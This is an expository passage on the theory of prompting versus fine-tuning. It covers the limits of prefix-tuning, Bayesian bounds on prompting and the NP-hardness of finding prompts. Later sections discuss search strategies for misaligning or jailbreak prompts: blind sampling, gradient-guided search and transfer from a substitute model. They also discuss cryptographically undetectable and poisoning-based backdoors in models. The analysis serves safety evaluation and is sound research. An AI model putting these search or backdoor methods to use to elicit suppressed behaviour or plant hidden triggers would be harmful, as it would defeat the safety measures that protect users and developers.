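For example, if a position gives 60, 30 and 10 percent of its attention to three content tokens and a prefix takes half, the tokens get 30, 15 and 5 percent. The ratios are still 6 to 3 to 1, and no prefix can change them. The output at position $i$ moves from its old value $t_i$ toward a fixed vector:

$$t'_i = A_{i0}\,W_V s + (1-A_{i0})\,t_i$$

With one prefix vector $s$, the content affects how far the output moves toward $W_V s$ but doesn't change $W_V s$ itself. With several prefix vectors, the endpoint can vary with the content, but only within the span of their value vectors. In experiments on the first layer of LLaMA, the endpoint hardly varied for trained prefixes, because attention was divided among the prefix vectors in almost the same way for all inputs. Fine-tuning can change the attention ratios by changing the query and key matrices.

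Petrov and colleagues' claim that prefix-tuning is strictly less powerful than full fine-tuning is too strong for a single attention layer. Without a prefix, the layer's output for a lone token is a linear function of that token, whatever the weights, as in Hsu and Lai's network without a prompt. A prefix can make the output nonlinear, because the share of attention it takes depends on the token. Each method can therefore do things in such a small network that the other can't, although a fine-tuned model can also produce nonlinear outputs if its context always begins with some fixed token.

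The exact limit also covers only one layer at a time, with the content vectors held fixed. The prefix changes the content vectors that enter the next layer, so it can change the attention ratios there. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a simplified network without MLPs, residual connections or normalization, the prefix can only rescale the original attention score between two tokens and add terms that each depend on one of them, whereas fine-tuning can change how the two tokens interact. An MLP between the attention layers complicates the effect, and the paper's evidence for complete networks is mainly experimental.

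### Sorting and counting with a prefix

The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of digits. One model with a single attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. Other models were trained equally often on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so without a prefix these models performed each task about a quarter of the time. The researchers then trained prefixes for these tasks and for two new ones. In one of the new tasks, "double histogram", the model replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so 2 5 2 becomes 2 1 2.

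| Tasks in the original training | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 85%, full fine-tuning |
| All four | Each of the four | 90 to 98% | high, full fine-tuning |
| All four | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% | not reported |
| All four | Double histogram | 0 to 1% | 92%, LoRA on the MLPs |

The prefix that scored 0 percent on the double histogram had as many trainable parameters as LoRA, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain its failure. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills the model learned in training, but can't teach it a completely new one. In the model that learned only to sort in ascending order, the attention head attends to the smallest digits first, and the prefix can't reverse that order.

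Like a failed prompt search, a failed attempt to train a prefix is weaker evidence than a proof, because training might miss a prefix that works. The sorting experiment also used a prefix of only one vector. The training method matters too. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that prefix-tuning matches full fine-tuning largely because of reparameterization, which generates the prefix in a way that gives its keys and values a shared structure. This structure reduces the number of examples needed to estimate a good prefix.

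The claim also became weaker. The original abstract says that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn tasks that require new attention patterns, but the version that Genewein and colleagues quote in their 2025 paper, discussed below, says they "may not be able to". Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

### Why some weights escape these limits

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to contradict this. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one soft prompt vector determines the answer to every possible one-token input. The vector is $(m(1)/V, \dots, m(V)/V)$, where $m(i)$ is the answer to token $i$. With four tokens, the vector (0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.75) makes the model answer 1 with 2, 2 with 1, 3 with 4 and 4 with 3. For input 3, the model takes the third coordinate, 1, and multiplies it by 4.

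This model can compute every function from tokens to tokens without changing its attention ratios, because its weights already implement the only skill it needs, looking up an entry in a table. An ordinary model has learned to process the embeddings of real tokens and may have no mechanism for reading such a vector. The universality proofs by Wang et al., Petrov et al. and Qiu et al. all use weights that can interpret a prompt, whether as an index, a set of samples or a program. The negative results apply to weights that can't do this, or to inputs chosen to make those weights fail.

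### Which tasks a Bayesian predictor can be prompted to do

A different way to find the limits of prompting is to ask what an ideally trained model would do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, assume that each training sequence comes from a task $\tau$ drawn from some distribution $P(\tau)$. The predictor with the lowest average error is then a mixture over tasks, which updates the weight of each task by Bayes' rule as it reads more tokens:

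$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

A text prompt can only supply evidence about $\tau$. If the target is a single task that the training distribution covers, a long enough prompt puts almost all the weight on that task, and the predictor then performs it nearly as well as possible. The elicitation theorem of Wolf and colleagues uses the same mechanism, which here applies to useful tasks.

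Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor trained on toss sequences from coins whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After a prompt of 1,000 tosses with 200 heads, this is 20.1 percent, and ten more heads in a row raise it only to 20.8 percent. The predictor now behaves almost exactly like one built for a coin with a 20 percent chance of heads.

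Prompting fails for a target that seems only slightly harder. Each sequence is generated by one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. One has a 20 percent chance of heads and the other an 80 percent chance. The ideal predictor for this target starts by giving heads a 50 percent chance, and its predictions then quickly approach either 20 or 80 percent, never exceeding 80. The table compares its predictions with those of the predictor trained on all coins.

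| Predictor | After 1 head | After 2 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| Trained on all coins, no prompt | 67% | 75% | 95% |
| Same, prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails | 56% | 60% | 86% |
| Same, prompt of 500 heads and 500 tails | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Starting from a uniform distribution over coins, updating on any prompt by Bayes' rule gives a distribution with a single peak. The target needs high weight on two separate values and low weight in between, so it can be out of reach even though training covered both of its coins.

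A prompt also can't make a model perform a task that training gave no weight, if the task requires behavior unlike that of every task in the training mixture. Predicting flips of a coin whose exact bias never occurred in training wouldn't meet this condition. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks would meet it for a large language model.

Experiments on small transformers and LSTMs tested the theory with prompts of six tokens or six vectors. For the single coin, no sequence of six tosses made the networks match the ideal predictor, but six soft prompt vectors did. The vectors put the networks into internal states that no six tosses would produce. For the two-coin target, soft prompts helped but never matched the ideal predictor, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning matched it on both types of network, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

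The Bayesian argument covers only text prompts, so it doesn't prove that soft prompts must fail on the two-coin sequences. Soft prompts can behave very differently from text prompts. In an experiment on untrained networks with random weights, they made a transformer predict these sequences nearly as well as the ideal predictor, at least up to the length used for tuning, but had almost no effect on an LSTM.

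The limits also depend on which tasks the mixture contains. A prompt can select "one of these two coins" if that is a task in the training distribution. In their appendix, Genewein and colleagues construct a mixture in which the prompt is a program that specifies the target distribution. They also consider Solomonoff's predictor, an idealized mixture over all computable distributions. It can be prompted to approximate any computable target, but the known argument needs very long prompts, which grow with the length of the text to predict. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

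### Context as an implicit weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer block that reads a context gives the same output as one that reads no context but has slightly different MLP weights. This seems to make prompting and fine-tuning equivalent.

The algebra is short. Let $a$ be the vector that enters the MLP for an input $x$ without the context, and $a_C$ the vector that enters it with context $C$. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. To imitate the context, the changed matrix must give $(W+\Delta W)\,a = W a_C$, and the smallest change that does this is

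$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

This matrix has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. A residual connection that bypasses the MLP needs a further correction, which can be made in the bias.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and checks it on a five-layer transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. For the block design in Google's Gemma models, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) derives exact changes to the MLP and normalization weights that reproduce the effect of the context. In tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon, the modified model generated the same tokens without the context as the original model did with the context, and the two models' logits were almost identical.

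These results leave open whether prompts can do everything that fine-tuning can, for two reasons. The first is that the update in the formula depends on the input, through $a$ and $a_C$, while fine-tuning makes one change to the weights for all inputs. Suppose $W$ is the identity in two dimensions and the context changes $a$ from (1, 0) to (1, 1) for one input. The resulting update leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so if the context also changes (0, 1) to (1, 1) for another input, that input needs a different update. One matrix could serve both, but it would then turn (1, 1) into (2, 2) for a third input, regardless of the context's effect on that input.

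The other reason is that the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every context has a matching weight change, but prompts could replace fine-tuning only if every useful weight change also had a matching context. The two-example dataset of Wang and colleagues is a counterexample for a single layer, since a small change to the MLP weights fits both examples but no prompt can.

### Learning algorithms inside the weights

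A prompt can still produce functions that never occurred in training if the weights implement a learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues cite proofs by Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues that transformers can fit linear models to examples in the prompt, for instance by gradient descent. The simplest case needs only attention without the softmax. Starting from a weight of zero, one gradient step on the squared error for examples $(x_i, y_i)$ gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction for a new input $x$ is

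$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is a sum of values $y_i$, each weighted by the match between a key $x_i$ and the query $x$, which is what attention computes. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the weight is 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

Here the examples have the same effect as a step of fine-tuning on a small linear model that the transformer simulates, not on the transformer's own weights. The prompt can produce a slope that never appeared in training, but no set of examples can make this attention layer output a parabola, because its output is always linear in $x$.

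Prompting often does better than fine-tuning in comparisons on large language models. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Lampinen, Agarwal, Chan and their colleagues in which models typically generalized more flexibly from examples in the context than from fine-tuning on them. These results are consistent with the theorems, because the comparisons measure what a model learns from a limited set of examples, while the theorems are about whether suitable weights or prompts exist at all. Better weights may exist even when fine-tuning on a few hundred examples doesn't find them, so a prompt can do better in such a comparison even though prompts can reach a smaller set of functions.

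A high score with many examples also doesn't show whether the model learned the task from them or recognized a task it had learned in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) lists several experiments that try to distinguish these cases, using regression problems, substitution ciphers and prompts with very many examples. A newly invented cipher can't appear in the training text, so a model that applies it correctly must have taken the key from the prompt, though the general skill of applying a cipher may still come from training. The paper also argues that training on informative contexts makes a model rely more on its context and less on what is stored in its weights. Training can therefore enlarge or shrink what prompts can do later.

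### New knowledge, new skills and existing ones

Prompts work most reliably when they select a behavior the model already has. In the sorting experiments, a prefix raised accuracy on a known task from about 25 percent to more than 90 percent. Such selection also explains why a model can lose a behavior in fine-tuning and regain it through a prompt. Petrov and colleagues infer from their theory that prompts can't steer a model toward new harmful behaviors, so successful jailbreaks indicate that safety training hides undesirable skills instead of removing them. That inference depends on the claim that prompts can't create new skills in large models, which they haven't established.

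A prompt can, however, supply new knowledge. If the prompt includes a company's price list, a model that can look things up in a text can answer questions about it, even if the list was not in its training data. How much knowledge a prompt can supply depends on the size of the context window and how well the model uses long texts. For facts without any pattern, the counting argument sets a minimum prompt length. Fine-tuning can add more of these facts, because the weights can store far more than the context window can hold.

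Whether a prompt can supply a new skill depends on how well the model can use a description of that skill. The small transformers of Petrov and colleagues could not read instructions, so a prefix could not teach them to count digits. The universal transformer can acquire the same skill from a short program. Large language models can follow many written procedures, and a new skill gained this way is partly a new combination of old ones. Petrov and colleagues predict that even a large number of translated sentences in the context will not enable a model to translate into a language it has never seen. But a prompt could also include a dictionary and a grammar, and success would then depend on how well the model can apply written rules.

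## Why a prompt can exist and still be hard to find

A proof can show that some prompt produces a behavior without identifying the prompt. Someone who wants to use the prompt must also find it with a practical amount of effort, and a developer who wants to rule the behavior out must prove that no such prompt exists. For the same model, the answers to whether a prompt exists, whether it can be found in practice, and whether its absence can be proved can be very different.

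### The cost of blind search

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a million prompts per second.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 4 years |
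| 4 tokens | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | 200,000 years |
| 10 tokens | $10^{47}$ | $3 \times 10^{33}$ years |

If many prompts work, a searcher can find one long before trying every prompt. Random sampling takes $1/q$ attempts on average, where $q$ is the share of prompts that work. If one in a million ten-token prompts works, sampling takes a million attempts on average, even though there are $10^{47}$ such prompts.

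A slightly better search is to let the unprompted model write texts and try each one as a prompt. In the setting of the elicitation theorem, Wolf and colleagues showed that most sufficiently long texts by the ill-behaved component work as misaligning prompts. The whole model writes each text at least $\alpha$ times as often as that component does, where $\alpha$ is the component's weight. If 90 percent of the component's texts work, then at least a share $0.9\alpha$ of the model's texts work too, so the search takes at most $1/(0.9\alpha)$ attempts on average. For the values of $\alpha$ suggested for Llama, between $e^{-18}$ and $e^{-30}$, this bound is between 73 million and 12 trillion attempts.

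Lowering $\alpha$ therefore raises this bound on the number of attempts much more than it lengthens the guaranteed prompt. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer adds only about three sentences to the prompt but multiplies the bound by a million. Safety training may protect a model against blind search much better than the guaranteed prompt length suggests, though a better-informed search can take far fewer attempts.

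### A network that checks a logical formula

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether some short prompt makes a given network produce a given short output is in NP, because one can check a proposed prompt by running the network on it.

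A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a formula like this one:

$$(z_1 \lor z_2 \lor z_3) \land (\lnot z_1 \lor \lnot z_2 \lor z_3) \land (\lnot z_1 \lor z_2 \lor \lnot z_3)$$

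The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each bracket is a clause, and all clauses must hold.

The prompt problem is NP-hard if the network is part of the input, because a network can evaluate a Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form on its prompt. The prompt contains one token for each variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause $j$, the network computes the number $t_j$ of true literals, which is a linear function of these bits. A ReLU neuron computes $\max(0, 1-t_j)$, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network gives "no" a logit of 0, gives "yes" a logit of 1/2 minus the number of failed clauses, and makes every other token much less likely, so "yes" is the most likely next token exactly when the prompt satisfies the formula.

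| Prompt | Failed clause | Logit of "yes" | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | first | −1/2 | no |
| 1 1 0 | second | −1/2 | no |
| 1 0 1 | third | −1/2 | no |
| 1 0 0 | none | +1/2 | yes |

One can try all eight prompts when the formula has three variables, but 300 variables give about $2 \times 10^{90}$ prompts. Finding one that produces "yes" amounts to solving the formula.

Yu, Liu and colleagues published a proof along these lines for transformers that generate text in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026). Their vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. A prompt makes a variable true by containing its token often enough, and false by leaving it out. The target answer lists the clauses in order, and the network makes each next token likely only if the corresponding clause holds. The researchers conclude that the problem is NP-complete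 (both NP-hard and in NP), even if the prompt has to work for only one question and answer. The result covers both greedy decoding and a version that requires the answer to have a certain probability.

The printed proof has two minor errors. It assumes equal attention weights, but the matrices it specifies give more weight to positions with matching tokens. It also omits a penalty from clause tokens already in the answer. Setting the query and key matrices to zero and repeating the prompt's tokens more often seems to fix both errors. Even without this proof, the simpler network above is enough to prove hardness under greedy decoding.

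The formula determines the weights and even the vocabulary, so the proof applies to networks built to be difficult and doesn't show whether the problem is hard for any particular trained model. A single model with a fixed context window has only finitely many prompts, and complexity theory doesn't classify a finite problem as hard, even if trying every prompt is infeasible. Yu and colleagues also point out that their results on finding the best possible prompt do not extend to methods that accept a locally best one.

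In the worst case, deciding whether a prompt exists is about as hard as finding it. Someone with a fast method for deciding whether any working prompt begins with given tokens could test each possible first token, keep one that passes, and continue with the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 tests. Finding a prompt can be harder than deciding whether one exists when a theorem guarantees existence without a search, as the elicitation theorem does.

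### Proving that no input works

A working prompt is a short proof that the output is reachable, but nobody knows a general way to give a similarly short proof that no such prompt exists. If every unreachable output had such a proof, NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check, would equal coNP, the corresponding class for "no" answers. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal.

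For the output layer alone, linear programming can quickly determine whether any hidden state makes a given token the greedy choice, so it is easy to prove when none does. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that a similar question is already hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output number.

Their proof uses a problem about graphs. Some pairs of points have a connection with a positive or negative weight, and the task is to divide the points into two groups so that the connections between the groups have a positive total weight. For weights $w_{ij}$, the corresponding network computes

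$$\phi(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(\max(0, x_i-x_j) + \max(0, x_j-x_i)\big) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|$$

with one term for each connected pair. If $x_i$ is 1 for every point in one group and 0 for every point in the other, $\phi(x)$ is the total weight between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that $\phi$ can be positive for some input only if some division has a positive total. With three points and weights of 3, −4 and −4, the three possible divisions have totals of −1, −1 and −8, so no input gives a positive output. For 100 points there are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ divisions to check.

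Deciding whether the network is surjective requires solving the same problem. Doubling the network's input doubles its output, so it can produce every number exactly when it can produce one positive and one negative number. Deciding surjectivity is therefore NP-complete for such networks. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem avoids this difficulty because the residual connection and normalization guarantee surjectivity for all weights.

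Verification is still hard when the inputs are restricted to a small region. Froese and colleagues prove that checking whether the output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard on any set of input vectors that contains a ball, however small. Earlier hardness proofs by Katz, Weng and their colleagues needed many outputs or many layers. The inputs in these results are freely chosen vectors, which are closer to soft prompts than to text. The problems become manageable when the input has only a few coordinates, but the hidden states of language models have hundreds or thousands.

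### When the shortest prompt is too long to write

The search problem gets harder still if prompts can be very long. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it without generating anything. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, and found that the answer depends on how one limits the text's length:

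- If the size of the problem grows at least in proportion to the length limit, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is simply a number, such as one billion, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of much harder problems. Writing "one billion" takes ten digits, but a candidate text may have a billion tokens.
- Without a limit, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every transformer.

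The hardness proofs use tiling puzzles, in which neighboring tiles must match. Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer that accepts a text only if it lists a correct tiling, so finding an accepted text means solving the puzzle. They rely on hardmax attention and leave open whether the proofs carry over to softmax.

If every number has a fixed number of bits, the question of whether a transformer accepts any text is decidable even without a length limit. For transformers whose position information repeats periodically, Sälzer and colleagues show that if any text is accepted, some accepted text has a length at most exponential in the network's size. Longer texts contain stretches that can be cut without changing the result. Searching every text up to that length could therefore prove that none is accepted, but the search would take far too long to carry out.

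Some small transformers accept only extremely long texts. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) constructs transformers that accept only the complete record of a machine counting in binary from all zeros to all ones. The counter has $2^n$ digits, so the record has at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, which is more than $10^{19}$ for $n=6$. No context window could hold this input, although it is easy to describe. The transformer stays small because it only has to compare each part of the record with the part before it.

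Some transformers use attention that selects a single position, always the first or always the last among the best matches. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is equally hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report a 2026 proof by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position information, if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

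Finding a prompt for a given output is easy with the universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues, because the prompt can encode a program that prints the output and halts. But if generation is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether it ever leads to that output. If an algorithm could decide this for the output 1, it could also decide whether any program halts. One would write a prompt that makes the transformer run the program, ignore its result and then output 1. The transformer would output 1 only if the program halts, so the algorithm's answer would settle whether it does. No algorithm can do this for all programs, a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936.

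Running the transformer can confirm that an output appears, but if there is no limit on the number of generated tokens, it cannot confirm that the output never will. If there is a limit, one can check by running the prompt until the limit is reached.

### Behaviors that cryptography can hide

Worst-case hardness leaves open whether someone could deliberately build a model whose hidden behavior only they can trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this is possible for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that seems normal, then use a secret key to slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

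Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a classifier can be altered so that, without a secret key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and altered versions will find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. For certain training methods, they also prove that even someone who examines the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether the model contains a hidden behavior. Those proofs assume that it is hard to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or to find a densely connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

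Draguns and colleagues (2024) constructed language models with the hidden behavior written directly into the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot get the same protection from defenders if the model learns the trigger condition only from the labels of manipulated training examples. If the attacker's training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and obtain a working copy of the condition. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a defender could reconstruct every hidden behavior that worked for the attacker.

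This result assumes that the defender already has examples containing the trigger. The theorem limits which conditions an attacker can install through labels, but a condition that is easy to learn from examples can still be very hard to discover without them. If the trigger is a random ten-token password, a few labelled examples may be enough to recognize it, but guessing it blindly would take about $10^{47}$ attempts. Kaneko likewise distinguishes reconstructing a condition from eliciting a single trigger.

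These results show that, under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can be guaranteed to find every hidden behavior in every model. They do not show that ordinary training creates such triggers.

### What makes search easier in practice

A search takes far fewer tries when the searcher can measure partial progress. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a hundred tries are enough. Similarly, finding a particular ten-token prompt takes at most 500,000 tries if each correct token gives a signal. SipIt uses such signals to recover a prompt from hidden states.

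How much progress a searcher can see depends on their access to the model. After the first four sentences of the idealized seven-sentence prompt from the elicitation theorem, a bad answer still appears only about once in 22,000 attempts. Someone who only reads the answers would notice almost no change by then, while someone who can see exact probabilities could measure the effect of each sentence. If there were 1,000 candidate sentences at each step and only one of them helped, finding all seven would take at most 7,000 tests with feedback at every step, but up to $10^{21}$ with feedback only on the complete prompt.

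Someone with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input vectors would affect a score. One computation gives these estimates for every coordinate at every position. A search over soft prompts can follow them directly, but they are only a rough guide for text, because replacing a token changes its vector a lot. A search that replaces one token at a time can also get stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves. In the network that checks a formula, for example, a prompt might violate only one clause out of a thousand while every prompt that satisfies them all is completely different.

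A model that substitutes for the ill-behaved component can remove most of the search for a prompt. In the Llama 2 experiment, Wolf and colleagues trained such a model on the undesired behavior and sampled ten texts from it. These texts shifted the original chat model's behavior without further optimization. By contrast, the bound for blind sampling is millions or trillions of attempts.

The experiment is also a case of transfer, in which a prompt found on one model works on another. In the mixture framework, transfer works if a text that raises the weight of the ill-behaved component in one model also does so in the other. Similar training data makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. The substitute model in this experiment was a modified copy of the target, so the test provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models. When transfer works, a searcher can do most of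 the search on a model they control and use the target only for a final check.

A small search can reach many targets. Bhargava and colleagues reached 46 percent of the targets drawn uniformly from Falcon-7b's vocabulary, trying at most about 26,000 of the $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts for each target. Each target may have a huge number of prompts that work, so this result doesn't show that the search can find a unique prompt among $10^{48}$. If random prompts made each of the roughly 65,000 tokens the greedy output equally often, 26,000 random prompts would reach a given target 33 percent of the time. Real models probably output some tokens much more often than others, so random search would do worse on the rest. Without a comparison to random search on the same model, it is hard to say how much guiding the search helped.

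Lewandowski and colleagues ran an automated search for a prompt that would make Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules. Their goal was harder, but they had a clear measure of partial progress, the number of rules the model already got right.

### What successful and failed searches show

A prompt found by search works on the inputs tested but may fail on others. A search that tries many prompts on a few examples may find one that works on those examples by chance. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to prevent this grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula gives about 94,000 examples to estimate the success rate within ten percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A simpler standard argument, which adds up the probability of a misleading result over all possible prompts, gives about 5,600.

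A search for a prompt can fail whether or not one exists. When Hsu and Lai gave every part of their network random weights, gradient descent found no useful soft prompt, even though they had constructed one that worked. Mishra and colleagues also failed to find prompts that reproduce steered hidden states, but there a theorem shows that no such prompt exists for almost all weights.

If the candidates are a random sample, failure puts an upper bound on the share of prompts that work. After 26,000 failures, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one prompt in 8,700 works. With $10^{48}$ possible prompts, there could still be about $10^{44}$ working ones. A guided search doesn't support even this conclusion, because its candidates aren't a random sample.

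A failed search is better evidence that a prompt is hard to find than that none exists. Someone with the same method, access and budget would probably fail too, but someone with a better method or access to the weights might succeed.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no working prompt exists if the search usually finds one when it does exist. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50 percent probability that a working prompt exists. If the search would find an existing prompt 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 9 percent. If it would find one only 10 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 47 percent.

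Evaluators can estimate this success rate by running random prompts, recording the outputs and testing how often the search finds a prompt that produces each output. The estimate may be too optimistic, because outputs of random prompts are probably easier to reach than behaviors that training has suppressed. For a trigger hidden by cryptography, the true success rate would be close to zero, so a failed search would provide almost no evidence that no trigger exists.
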